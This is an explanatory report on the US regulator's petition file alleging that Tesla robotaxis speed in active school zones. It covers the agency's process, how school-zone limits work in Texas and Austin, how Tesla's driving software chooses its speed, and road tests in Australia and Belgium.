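# The US review of Tesla robotaxis over speeding in school zones

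## What US regulators are reviewing

On 9 October 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards and can order recalls, opened a file on Tesla's driverless taxis (number DP26010). Someone had petitioned the agency to investigate them, alleging that the cars exceed posted speed limits in active school zones, where a lower limit applies near schools at certain times. NHTSA received the petition on 23 September and must first decide whether it justifies an investigation. The agency has not found that the cars sped or that they have a defect.

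The documents appeared on NHTSA's website on Monday 12 October, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, and no public reply has turned up since.

No decision on the petition had turned up by 6 December 2026 either. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026). On 2 December, the agency's ten newest files, opened between 23 October and 19 November, included none about Tesla. That makes an unannounced grant unlikely, since a grant would normally produce a new investigation. A denial would not appear in that list. NHTSA explains its denials in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, as it did for an earlier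 petition about the door releases of Tesla's Model 3.

### The agency, the software and the service

NHTSA sets performance requirements, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. The agency does not approve new cars before they go on sale, but it investigates when a certified vehicle appears to fall short. Separately, its Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) reads public complaints, reviews petitions and investigates possible safety defects, which can exist even in a car that meets every written standard. A defect can be in software as well as hardware. A recall formally requires the manufacturer to remedy the defect, and for software the remedy may be an over-the-air update.

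The petition concerns cars with an automated driving system (ADS) engaged. An ADS is hardware and software that does all the driving under set conditions without relying on a human to supervise. With driver assistance, the software steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must supervise it the whole time. Tesla sells driver assistance to car owners as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a name that can cause confusion. Senator Markey's office (2026) stressed in a June letter to NHTSA that this product needs active supervision and does not make a car autonomous.

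When a Tesla owner's car goes too fast past a school, the person in the driver's seat should notice and brake. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no such duty, so if the software picks the wrong speed, there may be nobody to correct it. Claims Journal notes that some of Tesla's taxis still carry human safety monitors, but NHTSA's file does not separate cars with a monitor from cars without one.

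Tesla uses the name Robotaxi for both its ride service and the cars in it. The service began in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Tesla planned to keep them away from bad weather and difficult intersections, and would not carry anyone under 18. Within days, NHTSA asked Tesla about online videos, including one of a car allegedly speeding. By early September 2026, the service also operated in five other cities in Texas and Florida, according to Fortune (2026). The early cars were Model Ys, which are SUVs with a steering wheel and pedals. On 3 September 2026, Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seater that has neither, to the paid service in Austin.

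### What is in the file

The public file, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), is one page long. Most of it is a standard form.

The form lists the product as "MY 2026 Tesla Robotaxi (Model Y and Cybercab)", where MY stands for model year. That excludes privately owned Model Ys, including those whose owners use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and robotaxis from any other model year. The form estimates the population at 1,000 vehicles. It describes the problem in one sentence, which repeats the petitioner's allegation without adding a speed, street or date.

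NHTSA lists four reports in a table of incidents, sorted by source. One was a complaint to its defects office (ODI), and three are listed under "Other". None came from the manufacturer or from the death and injury claims that manufacturers must send to NHTSA under early warning reporting. The table lists no crashes, fires, injuries or deaths.

The zero for the manufacturer means only that the file contains no report from Tesla. Tesla's driving logs might include many relevant trips or none.

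NHTSA describes the three "Other" incidents as social media reports included in the petition. The petitioner also supplied three links to video footage, according to NHTSA's summary, and these are almost certainly the same three items. So at least three of the four incidents came from one person's submission.

The fourth may also have come from the petition. NHTSA directs readers to the petition under ODI number 11766676, which suggests that the agency logged it in the same database as ordinary complaints. If so, the single ODI complaint is probably the petition itself, and the total of four counts the petition once as a complaint and three more times through its videos. NHTSA does not say whether this is the case.

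The file could also have come from at least one other submission. VehicleFlaws' *2026 TESLA ROBOTAXI (MODEL Y)*, a third-party copy of NHTSA's complaint records, includes an older complaint about the same product. It describes a robotaxi in Austin crossing a double yellow line, and the same or a related car doing about 39 mph in a 30 mph zone. But the petition seems the likelier source, because the complaint doesn't mention a school. If so, the file rests on one submission, and "four incidents" does not mean four witnesses.

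The petitioner is anonymous, according to *特斯拉自駕計程車疑校區超速 美安全機構啟動審查* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on Business Insider.

What the videos show is the biggest gap in the public account. Bloomberg's report adds only that they cover several incidents. To judge any one of them, a viewer would need to know:

- where and when the car was driving
- what limit the signs posted, and whether the school zone was active at that moment
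- how fast the car was going, and how anyone measured it

NHTSA's page doesn't give the cars' speeds or the number of cars and streets involved. The allegation as the agency words it would cover a car doing either 23 or 40 mph in an active 20 mph zone. It would also cover three clips of the same car on the same street.

The file on the robotaxi petition looks small next to the one for PE25012, an investigation NHTSA has already opened into Tesla's Full Self-Driving. In a letter to Tesla about that investigation, NHTSA counted 62 complaints, 14 reports submitted under its crash-reporting order, and 4 media reports. The comparison is a little unfair to the petitioner, because Full Self-Driving runs on far more cars, each with an owner who can complain, while a robotaxi passenger may not be watching the speed.

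### Why "probe" is too strong a word

NHTSA has not begun a preliminary evaluation, the official name for the first stage of a defect investigation, of the school-zone allegation. Bloomberg uses "probe" in its headline and "preliminary probe" in its text, which is easy to confuse with that term. Lambert's subheading, "A petition, not an investigation (yet)", is more accurate.

NHTSA's own paperwork contributes to the confusion between petitions and investigations. The form for DP26010 has the word "Investigation" printed before the number, although DP stands for "defect petition". The agency's public list also mixes petitions with actual investigations. Four of NHTSA's ten newest files are petitions, about breathalyzer ignition locks, foggy windshields in a Hyundai, landing gear on trailers, and engine wear in Ford vans and trucks. Anyone may ask NHTSA to investigate a possible defect, so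 a petition file is weak evidence that the complaint is strong.

If NHTSA grants the petition, it will open a defect investigation, which can end in a recall. The agency investigated Waymo, the Alphabet-owned robotaxi company, over cars that passed stopped school buses, and a recall followed. If NHTSA denies the petition, the matter can end without a defect investigation.

NHTSA opened the school-zone file 16 days after it received the petition. It took between 60 and 132 days to open each of the next four petition files, counting in one case from the date written on the petition. The agency has not explained the difference. Staff may have given priority to an allegation about children and driverless cars, or the petition may have been quick to process because it was short and had three links. The speed is weak evidence of how seriously NHTSA takes the claim and no evidence of whether the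 claim is true.

### The separate audit of the Cybercab

NHTSA does have a formal inquiry open into part of Tesla's driverless fleet, but on a different question. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the opening page of file AQ26002, the agency is examining how Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, the binding federal rules on vehicle equipment and performance. NHTSA dated the file 3 September 2026, the day the Cybercab entered commercial service, and announced it the next day. The agency's vehicle safety compliance office is handling the inquiry, as WardsAuto reported, while the defects office is handling DP26010.

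The Cybercab has no permanently attached brake pedal, accelerator, steering wheel or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA that the car complies with all applicable standards, and the dispute is over which standards apply. A company might conclude, for example, that a rule about brake pedals does not apply to a car without one. NHTSA wants to know how far Tesla's certification depended on such conclusions.

Tesla could have asked for an exemption instead, as Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, did. Zoox won approval in July 2026. *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026), published the day after the Cybercab's debut, contrasts the two companies' approaches. Zoox had earlier certified its own cabs and faced a federal inquiry as a result, according to Fortune.

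NHTSA does not oppose cars like this in principle. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), Tesla and the Trump administration both want to remove regulatory barriers to autonomous vehicles and may differ mainly over the pace. NHTSA says it has begun work on eight new sets of rules, on subjects such as brake pedals, windshield wipers and rearview mirrors. It says "existing standards remain in force" until it finishes.

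Lambert reports that a Special Order about the Cybercab's certification followed the audit. A Special Order is a legal demand for information that the recipient must answer. Lambert counts the order, the audit and the petition file as three federal actions against Tesla's driverless fleet in about five weeks. The count is correct, but it combines two unrelated issues, equipment standards and speeding near schools. A Cybercab could meet every equipment standard and still drive too fast past a school, and so could a Model Y robotaxi, which has pedals.

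### How many cars 1,000 might mean

The estimate of 1,000 vehicles drew some attention because Tesla does not disclose how many robotaxis it runs. Lambert called it the first federal number he had seen for the size of the fleet, but the estimate probably does not measure fleet size.

Five weeks earlier, in the audit file of 3 September, NHTSA had given the same figure of 1,000 for Cybercabs alone, while noting on the same page that Tesla had deployed only "a small number" of them. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs* (2026) could lead a hasty reader to think that that many were already on the road. The Associated Press, in a report NOTUS carried as *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026), wrote that Tesla had sent "dozens" into the streets. In October NHTSA added the Model Ys to the description but kept the estimate at 1,000. If both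 figures were counts of cars in service, adding a second model should have raised the total.

| Date | Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | a dozen or so | cars at the Austin launch | Insurance Journal |
| June 2026 | a few dozen | active cars in Austin, Dallas and Houston, as community trackers counted them | Lambert |
| 3 September 2026 | dozens | Cybercabs on the streets of Austin on launch day | NOTUS |
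| 3 September 2026 | 1,000 (estimate) | Cybercabs, in the certification audit | NHTSA |
| 9 October 2026 | 1,000 (estimate) | Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis, in the petition file | NHTSA |

There are two reasonable guesses about where the 1,000 figure comes from. Stan wrote that Tesla had self-certified "up to 1,000" Cybercabs, so NHTSA may have copied that maximum into the petition file. Lambert suspects that the agency is using the number of vehicles Tesla has registered for the service with the Texas motor vehicle department, not all of which are active. In either case, the figure would not be a count of cars in service. Tesla has probably expanded its working fleet since the trackers' count in June, but these figures don't show by how much.

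NHTSA may know how many cars Tesla's Austin service was running, but the public does not. The head of NHTSA's defects office wrote to Tesla on 1 July 2025 to ask for that number, among other things, according to Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025). Tesla answered in meetings and asked for confidential treatment, and NHTSA has released no public version of the reply. The fleet size matters for judging the petition because three videos of speeding would be more worrying from a fleet of 50 cars than from a fleet of 1,000.

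## How a school-zone speed limit works and what a driverless car must do to obey it

The petition alleges speeding in *active* school zones, meaning those where the school limit is in effect. This limit is harder to obey than an ordinary one because it can change with the time of day. The last posted limit applies at any hour on most streets, but a sign near a school may set a limit of 20 mph at 7:30 on a Tuesday morning and have no effect at 10. A driverless car must know the limit and where it begins and ends, as it would anywhere, and must also work out whether the limit applies at that moment.

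### The forms the limit can take

US states follow a national manual of road signs or their own version of it. The manual's part on schools, the Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Control for School Areas* (2023), describes the usual sign as a "SCHOOL" plaque above an ordinary speed limit sign, with a plaque below giving the times when the limit applies. The bottom plaque comes in several versions, and an electronic sign can replace all three parts.

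| Form | When the limit applies | What the car must establish besides the number |
|---|---|---|
| "When flashing" | while a yellow beacon on the sign flashes | whether the beacon is flashing |
| Posted hours | between the times on the plaque | the times, the current time and usually whether it is a school day |
| Posted days, such as Monday to Friday | on those days, often at set hours | whether school holidays count |
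| "When children are present" | when children are near the road | who is a child, and how near is near enough |
| Electronic sign | while the number shows | whether the display is on |

The National Committee on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (NCUTCD), which recommends changes to the manual, prefers the flashing beacon for automated driving. Its proposal, *School Zone When Flashing for CAV* (2025), points out that people take "7:30–8:30 AM" to apply only on school days, while software takes the words literally. "Monday to Friday" leaves unclear whether the limit applies in summer. "When children are present" is hard even for people to judge, since someone in a hoodie and jeans could be an adult or a child.

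The committee approved the proposal in June 2025, but only federal rulemaking can change the manual. The proposal's argument is about the wording of the signs, and it includes no test of how often driving software misreads them.

Some cities legally define the vaguest kind of school-zone limit, which applies when children are present. *Speed limit in school zones*, from the City of Auburn, Washington, counts children who are in a crosswalk or at the curb and about to cross. To apply the second test, a car would have to predict whether a child on the sidewalk is about to cross.

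### How Texas and Austin set theirs

Texas has its own version of the manual, and the current edition took effect on 18 January 2026 (Villarreal, 2025, *2025 Texas Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices List of Changes*). The state transportation department (TxDOT) requires flashing beacons where it is responsible for the signs (TxDOT, *School Speed Zones*). Cities may use the other forms.

A robotaxi in Texas therefore can't rely on every school zone having a beacon. Houston, where Tesla also runs its service, had 1,700 school speed zones but 1,400 beacons, according to Houston Public Works' *School Zone Speed Ordinance Updates* (2023). At least 300 zones had no beacon, and probably more, because many zones have one at each end. Austin had 560 beacons in 330 zones in 2019. At that ratio, Houston's beacons would cover about half its zones, although the two cities may count zones differently.

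Texas has no single school-zone speed limit either. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram repeats a law firm's statement that the limit in an active Texas zone is 20 mph, but the state's guidance is more flexible. TxDOT's *Developing Strip Maps* advises against any school limit above 35 mph. It also sets a guideline based on the 85th-percentile speed, which 85% of drivers stay at or below. Where that speed is 50 mph or less, the school limit should be no more than 15 mph below it or below the normal limit. That allows 20 mph on a typical 35 mph street, while a 45 mph road would normally get 30 mph or more. Faster roads need a buffer zone, which can have its own part-time limit. On a 70 mph highway, a car might pass a flashing 55 mph sign and then a flashing 35 mph sign.

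School-zone speed limits in Austin are often 20 mph. The beacons usually flash from 6:45 to 8 a.m. and from 2:30 to 4:30 p.m., though times vary by school (Moses, 2019, *City to test school zone beacons*). TxDOT generally advises running them from about 45 minutes before school opens until classes begin, during lunch, and for 30 minutes after school closes. Schools and beacon operators can also agree on extra hours for school events.

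Austin had 750 beacons by August 2025, according to Community Impact's *Drivers reminded to remain alert as students return to school this week* (2025). A 2024 upgrade lets the city manage all of them remotely, which a city official said cut school-zone service requests by 75%.

School zones in Austin don't all become active on the same date, because the city has schools from several districts with different start dates. In August 2025 classes began on the 11th in the Del Valle district and on the 19th in the Austin district. The City of Austin's *Slow Down, School Zones Go Live Three Days Before Classes Start* explains that the beacons come on three weekdays early so that drivers can get used to them. By that rule, Del Valle's zones went live on 6 August and the Austin district's on 14 August. For about a week, a car could pass an active zone in one district and an inactive one in the other.

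In Sunset Valley, a small city surrounded by Austin, the 20 mph school-zone limit applies during posted hours. The city code lets officials change the hours and the signs whenever the Austin school district changes the local elementary school's timetable. A robotaxi could go from a flashing-beacon zone to a posted-hours zone within a few minutes.

### How far ahead the car has to know

A car cannot slow down instantly, so it has to recognize the zone before reaching it. Suppose a robotaxi is doing 35 mph (15.6 meters per second) and the school limit is 20 mph (8.9 meters per second). A comfortable rate of slowing is about 1.5 m/s². The distance it needs is the difference between the squares of the two speeds, divided by twice that rate:

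(15.6² − 8.9²) ÷ (2 × 1.5) ≈ 55 meters

If the car starts to slow only when it reaches the sign, it will exceed the limit for the 55 meters (180 feet) it needs to slow down, or about four and a half seconds. Braking twice as hard would halve the distance, but passengers would feel it and the driver behind would have less time to react.

The national manual recommends starting the lower limit between 200 and 500 feet before the school grounds or a school crossing. If the limit starts 200 feet before the school grounds, the late-braking car slows to 20 mph with only 20 feet left. If it also takes one second to react, it reaches the grounds at about 23 mph.

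The manual requires a school warning sign ahead of the zone and recommends a second sign announcing the lower limit if the drop is more than 10 mph. On a 35 mph street with a 20 mph zone, a car should therefore pass two signs before the limit begins, but neither sign shows whether the limit is active.

### Where each step can fail

A truck in the next lane can hide a school-zone sign during the few seconds when the car needs to see it. Turning into a zone is harder, because a car coming from a side street or driveway may pass no sign at all. The manual lets road agencies warn turning drivers with an arrow plaque but does not require it. A robotaxi can also start a trip in the middle of a zone. If the beacon starts flashing behind the car while it is stopped at the curb to pick someone up, its forward cameras will miss the change.

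A driverless car may get the limit wrong by reading a sign meant for another road. The Texas manual's new part on automated vehicles, TxDOT's *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2025), suggests that agencies make clear which road or lane a sign applies to, for example where parallel roads have different limits. School signs may also include a display of each approaching driver's speed. Software that mistook this display for the limit would not detect that the car was speeding, because it would be comparing the car's speed with itself.

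A flashing beacon is dark part of the time, so a driverless car can't conclude from one dark camera frame that the school-zone limit is inactive. If the software watches for two seconds at 35 mph, the car travels 31 meters before it starts to slow. To reach 20 mph by the sign, it therefore needs a clear view of the beacon from about 86 meters away. LED lamps can also flicker too fast for people to notice, and a camera may capture them while they are dark. For this reason, TxDOT tells agencies to consider the refresh rate of LED signs and traffic signals. Missing a flash is dangerous because the car then treats an active school zone as an ordinary street.

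Posted hours are hard to read from far enough away to slow down in time. On an ordinary road, the plaque with the hours is only 12 inches high and has two lines of text. A hypothetical camera, not based on any company's hardware, might have 1,280 pixels across a 50-degree view. At 55 meters, the whole plaque would be about 8 pixels high in its image, with less than 3 pixels for each line. With 3,000 pixels across the same view, each line would get about 6, which is still marginal. The speed limit is on a much larger sign, so a car might read "20" well before it can read the hours when that limit applies.

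A school calendar can help a car interpret posted hours, but it can be a poor guide to when beacons flash. In 2026 someone complained to Austin's non-emergency 311 service that a 20 mph beacon was flashing at a closed school. According to the reply in Austin 311's *School Zone Beacon*, the school district was adding and removing bus hubs, and every school-zone beacon would flash until further notice. A car that relied on school hours would have ignored those beacons, even though the signs set a lower limit whenever they flash.

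Residents can be wrong about when a school-zone beacon should flash. In 2026, someone complained to Austin 311 that a beacon was flashing "after hours", but staff checked the remote system and found that the beacon was following its normal schedule. In 2024, Austin 311 received a report of a beacon flashing at 7:54 p.m. beside an empty school parking lot.

A driverless car can avoid much of this difficulty by slowing down whenever it can't determine whether a zone is active. Driving 400 meters at 20 mph instead of 35 takes about 19 seconds longer. Human drivers who know the zone is inactive will come up behind the car at 35 mph, but slowing down unnecessarily still seems a much better mistake than driving at 35 mph through an active zone.

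A driverless car can recognize a school zone and still speed if it matches the surrounding traffic. The City of Seattle's *Flashing Beacon Policy* (2026) summarizes a study of 24 school zones in Texas, which found that drivers went faster at times further from the start or end of the school day. The increase appeared more than 20 minutes from the bell, when a beacon may still be flashing. About half the practitioners in the study's survey said that setting the active times was an issue. A robotaxi that kept up with other cars while the beacon was flashing could therefore break the limit. Any driving software has to decide whether the posted limit or the surrounding traffic takes priority.

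A driverless car must recognize where a school zone ends. The current Texas manual requires an "END SCHOOL ZONE" plaque above an ordinary speed limit sign, so one post marks the end and shows the new limit. Missing it would usually just leave the car driving too slowly, which is less serious than speeding up too early. TxDOT tells its engineers never to change the regular limit inside a school zone, because an ordinary speed limit sign there would end the school limit early. Even on a correctly signed street, software that wrongly picked up such a sign from a nearby road could speed the car up too soon.

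### Cameras, maps, live data and remote instructions

Cameras show the street as it is now, so they can pick up a sign installed yesterday or a beacon flashing on an unexpected day. But they need a clear view, and they may get it too late for the car to brake gently.

If a car has a stored map of the zone's boundaries, it can start slowing before the sign comes into view, so a truck blocking the sign or a turn from a side street matters much less. The map can also mark where the zone ends, but it goes out of date. The number of beacons in Austin rose from 560 to 750 between 2019 and 2025. A map of locations also doesn't show whether a particular beacon is flashing.

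Live data could fill that gap. Austin can already check its beacons remotely, so in principle it could send their status to cars. The Texas manual describes similar links between vehicles and roadside equipment as a useful complement for traffic signals, roadworks and rail crossings. A live feed would work even when a corner or a truck hid the beacon from the car, but it would depend on a connection and accurate reporting. If a lamp burned out while the system still listed it as flashing, a car using the feed would slow down while the drivers around it would not.

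Remote instructions from the company suit exceptions that affect a whole city. When Austin decided to leave every beacon flashing, an operator could have told the whole fleet to treat every beacon zone as active, but only if someone at the company had heard about the change. Remote instructions are poorly suited to a single hidden beacon because the car has only a few seconds to react.

The safest design probably uses a map to locate school zones and cameras or a live feed to determine whether the limit is active, with the car taking the lower speed when these sources conflict. TxDOT notes that automated vehicles can combine sensors with detailed maps and information from infrastructure, but not every car does. The combination also needs a sensible rule for conflicts, because a car that follows the map whenever its cameras see no flash will often slow down unnecessarily, while one that always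 follows its cameras gets little protection from the map when a beacon is hidden.

Companies can get at least the locations of Austin's beacons fairly easily. The City of Austin publishes *School Zone Beacons*, a dataset it describes as updated daily, though it does not guarantee the data's accuracy and warns that the data may not suit engineering purposes. The federal data catalog also lists a broader dataset, the city's *Flashing Beacons* (2020), in an entry updated in March 2026.

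Austin's Autonomous Vehicle Working Group had given Tesla maps of schools and school zones by the time the company's service launched in June 2025, according to Streetsblog USA's *Are Tesla’s First Robotaxis Safe For U.S. Roads?*. It is therefore hard to blame any speeding in Austin on Tesla not knowing where the zones were. But the article does not mention the zones' hours or live beacon status, and Tesla may not have loaded the maps into its cars or kept them current.

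## How Tesla's software chooses its speed, and where it has gone wrong

Even a perfect map of Austin's school zones would slow a car only if the software used it to lower the car's speed. Tesla has published a fair amount about how its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) product chooses a speed, but much less about how the Robotaxi does.

### What goes into the choice of speed

The supervised product relies on a neural network, which is software that learns from examples. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, describes a network that learns to imitate safe, high-quality human driving. In Europe alone, Tesla's trained operators drove almost 2 million miles by hand to collect data for it. The network chooses a path by weighing probabilities instead of working through a list of written traffic rules. Tesla gives this as one reason the product does not fit European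 regulations designed for rule-based systems.

Human drivers often exceed speed limits, so software that imitates them may also speed unless Tesla chooses its examples carefully or sets a separate cap. Tesla does set a cap, but it can be higher than the posted limit.

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the Model Y manual, lists five things that determine the car's speed: the speed profile the driver has chosen, navigation data, past data from other Teslas, the speed of nearby vehicles, and posted limits. Tesla does not explain how the software weighs them or which takes priority when they conflict. The software mainly uses the car's cameras, but Tesla tells owners that up-to-date maps make it more accurate.

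The speed profiles are:

- Sloth, which drives at or below the speed limit
- Chill, which keeps to slower lanes and rarely changes lane
- Standard, which drives at "normal speed" and adjusts to the flow of traffic
- Hurry, which drives faster and changes lane more often
- Mad Max, which is faster again

Sloth is the default profile in this edition of the manual and the only one that Tesla describes as staying within the limit. The chapter has no entry on school zones, and Tesla's release notes for a November 2025 version mention better handling of school buses but not school zones. Neither document shows whether the software treats a school-zone speed limit differently from any other.

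Little of this is certain to apply to the Robotaxi. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla’s Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior*, described the Robotaxi's technology as an "unsupervised" version of the supervised product, so the neural network and the reliance on cameras almost certainly carry over. But no public manual for the Robotaxi has turned up, and it is unknown whether its cars use anything like the speed profiles, whether Tesla lets them exceed the limit to match traffic, or whether they have a special rule for school zones.

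### Wrong limit, or right limit and too fast

A robotaxi could speed past a school because its software is using the wrong limit, or because it has the right limit and drives faster anyway, as many people do. NHTSA's summary of the petition is consistent with both explanations.

Software can get the speed limit wrong even if the cameras work well. Tesla's *Speed Assist*, an older manual page about a feature that warns drivers about speeding, lists hidden signs, unusual sign formats, outdated maps and recently changed limits among the causes. One owner complained to NHTSA that the limit on the car's screen differed from the posted one more than a third of the time and sometimes dropped from 55 to 25 mph in the middle of a highway. That is one person's estimate, but it shows that the displayed limit can be too low as well as too high.

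Tesla's software can exceed a speed limit deliberately, even when it has identified the limit correctly. Tesla asked European regulators to let the supervised product exceed the detected limit in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic. newmobility.news' *Flanders allows Tesla’s FSD Supervised on public roads (update)* (2026) reports that Sweden's transport agency was "quite surprised" to learn that Tesla allowed this and thought it should not be permitted.

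To support its request, Tesla analyzed 708 random samples from its European test cars. In every sample, a function called "vision max speed" had raised the car's maximum above the limit the software had determined, the car was exceeding that limit, and at least one other vehicle was nearby. In 98% of the 680 samples left after Tesla removed low-speed cases, the car was going no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic. In the other 12, it was going slightly faster than the median but no faster than the fastest vehicle.

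These results suggest that the car rarely outpaces the traffic around it. They can't show how often the car speeds, because Tesla only picked samples in which the car was already over the speed limit it had determined. The samples also mix cases where the car determined the limit correctly with cases where it didn't.

Tesla defends the function as a way to correct for wrong speed limits. If the software has a limit of 25 mph for a 55 mph highway, keeping up with other cars is safer than obeying that limit. But the same function could do harm in an active school zone. If the software correctly has a limit of 20 mph while the drivers around it are doing 30, the function would take the car to 30.

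Suppose a robotaxi speeds on a 35 mph street where an active school zone lowers the limit to 20 mph. The two explanations would leave different evidence:

| | The software has the wrong limit | The software has the right limit but drives faster |
|---|---|---|
| Video | The car does about 35 mph even on an empty street. If a screen shows the limit, it shows 35. | The car keeps up with traffic and may slow down when alone. If a screen shows the limit, it shows 20. |
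| Vehicle log | Limit in use: 35 mph | Limit in use: 20 mph, with a higher maximum speed |
| Repair | Better sign reading, better maps, or a fix to the step that applies the limit | A cap at the school limit, whatever other cars are doing |

A video taken from the sidewalk may not show whether a robotaxi is using the wrong speed limit or matching traffic. If every car on the street is doing 35 mph, the robotaxi looks the same in both cases.

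How far a car exceeds the limit can also help show why it was speeding. In a 20 mph zone, an excess of 3 mph would suggest that the software has a built-in tolerance of about 15%, while an excess of 15 mph would suggest that the car was doing 35 mph because it missed the zone or was keeping up with fast traffic.

The log would be much better evidence, as long as it records both the limit in use and the maximum speed. Tesla evidently had both numbers for its European test cars, because it used them to select the 708 samples. If robotaxis record the same data, Tesla could run a similar search for Austin's school zones and see which explanation fits each case.

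The two problems need different fixes. If the software wrongly has the limit as 35 mph, a strict cap would still let the car drive at 35. Better sign reading could correct that error, but it would not slow a car that already has the right limit and exceeds it to match traffic. The cap is probably the easier change, but it would leave the robotaxi driving more slowly than the cars around it.

### The 2023 recall and the first robotaxi rides

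Tesla's software had trouble with speed limits before the robotaxi service began. In February 2023 Tesla recalled more than 362,000 vehicles after NHTSA said their driver-assistance system might let them break local traffic laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla Robotaxi videos show speeding, driving into wrong lane*. The recall was partly because the system, then called Full Self-Driving Beta, responded poorly to changes in posted speed limits. School zones involve such changes, but Tesla has released at least two major versions of the software since then, so the recall is weak evidence about the cars on the road in 2026.

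The first videos of robotaxis speeding came on the service's opening day in June 2025. In one, which the Los Angeles Times described, a car carrying the Tesla investor Sawyer Merritt reached 35 mph soon after passing a 30 mph sign. Herbert Ong, a YouTuber, was livestreaming from another car when it went over a 35 mph limit. "It's going at 39 right now, which is perfect," Ong said, explaining that the car was keeping up with traffic.

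Ong's explanation is plausible, but a passenger can't see why the software chose 39 mph. Merritt's car is harder to interpret because it may have missed the sign or been using a maximum above 30 mph. Both cars exceeded the limit by only 4 or 5 mph, and neither account mentions a school zone. The videos still show that the driverless version could exceed a posted limit on its first day, with Tesla safety monitors in the front seats.

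NHTSA contacted Tesla the next day for more information about these videos and others, including one of a robotaxi entering a lane for oncoming traffic. Jason Turchin, a product liability lawyer, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this did not amount to an investigation. The same day, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep confidential its answers to earlier questions about the service, including questions about the cars' safety in poor weather, Insurance Journal reported. The City of Austin had received no safety incident reports about the robotaxis that weekend. No public finding by NHTSA about the speeding videos has turned up.

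### The faster profiles of late 2025

In late 2025 Tesla gave owners of the supervised product less direct control over speed. Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* (2025), a copy of the release notes for version 14.1.4, describes the change. Drivers could previously set exactly how far the car could exceed the limit with a scroll wheel on the steering wheel. The wheel now switched between speed profiles, and Tesla added a new least assertive profile, Sloth, and a new most assertive one, Mad Max. More assertive profiles had higher maximum speeds. Tesla warned that the speed the software chose "may differ from the speed limit" and that drivers remained responsible for it.

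Some owners disliked the change. In an October 2025 complaint to NHTSA (2025), the owner of a 2026 Model Y wrote that every profile except Sloth could unexpectedly go 15 mph over the limit. Another owner told NHTSA (2025) that the Standard profile often sped on highways. The previous version would have let this owner set a maximum of 10% or 15% above the limit.

Neither complaint mentions a school, and being in NHTSA's database doesn't show that an owner's account is correct. But both owners objected to the speed the software chose rather than to a misread sign. If a car could go 15 mph over the limit in any setting, it might do 35 mph in a 20 mph school zone. Tesla may reduce the margin at low limits, but the release notes don't mention it.

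Tesla had built illegal human habits into its driving profiles before. According to InsideEVs, an earlier set had three profiles, Chill, Average and Assertive, and the last two allowed rolling stops, in which a car passes a stop sign without fully stopping.

The controls still vary by country. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* manual for New Zealand describes a setting for the percentage by which the car may exceed the detected speed limit. A car tested in Belgium in 2026 had a similar setting.

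### Road tests in Australia and Belgium

The test closest to the petition's subject took place in Queensland, Australia, where a University of Queensland team used a Model Y with the supervised system every day for more than 100 days (Zheng 2026, *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days*). The researchers recorded over 500 events in which the driver had to intervene or the system showed an important limitation. At speed limits that apply only at certain times, such as in school zones, they had to intervene more than 90% of the time.

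That is a very high rate, but Zheng does not give the number of zones or say how many interventions were for speeding. In one case the car kept to a school limit in the evening, long after the school had closed. The software presumably read the number on the sign without determining whether the limit applied. The same weakness could make a car drive too fast in the morning, when the limit does apply.

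The Belgian test measured speed more precisely. Geert van Waeg of johanna.be, a Brussels group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, ran it on 20–22 July 2026. The group drove about 400 km in dry weather in a Tesla Model 3 with version 14.2.2.6 of the supervised software, while a camera filmed the road and the car's screen together. According to *Tesla FSD* (Machnig, 2026), the group set the car to go 0% over the limit and turned off Contextual Max Speed. This is probably the function that lets the car match faster traffic. With these settings, the car should not have exceeded the limit its software had identified, so the test mainly checked whether that limit was correct.

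In Brussels the group chose 29 stretches of road where a 30 km/h (19 mph) limit interrupts a 50 km/h (31 mph) road, mostly near schools. It drove some of them up to five times, for 59 passes in total. The car exceeded the limit on 16 of the 29 stretches, or 55%, and averaged 44 km/h (27 mph) on those. The screen showed the driver the wrong limit in about 90% of cases.

The car's response to the signs is the most useful result. The group looked at 21 signs marking the start of a 30 km/h zone:

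| What happened at the sign | Number of signs |
|---|---|
| The screen did not show 30 | 6 |
| The screen showed 30 briefly, but the car did not adopt it | 12 |
| The car adopted 30 as its limit | 3 |

The software had read the sign correctly in 12 of the 18 failures, so better cameras would not fix those. Sometimes the displayed limit changed to 30 km/h and returned to 50 a third of a second later. An average speed of 44 km/h is also consistent with a car using a limit of 50.

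To check whether the signs were at fault, the group drove seven of the stretches in a car-share Citroën C3. The car's ordinary sign-reading system identified all seven zone signs and warned the driver about speeding. The Tesla showed 30 km/h on only one of those stretches.

Van Waeg suspects that the software mistakes the zone sign for one that ends a restriction. A stored map with the old limit could produce the same result if it overrode the cameras. The videos don't show which of these is the cause, but Tesla's logs probably would.

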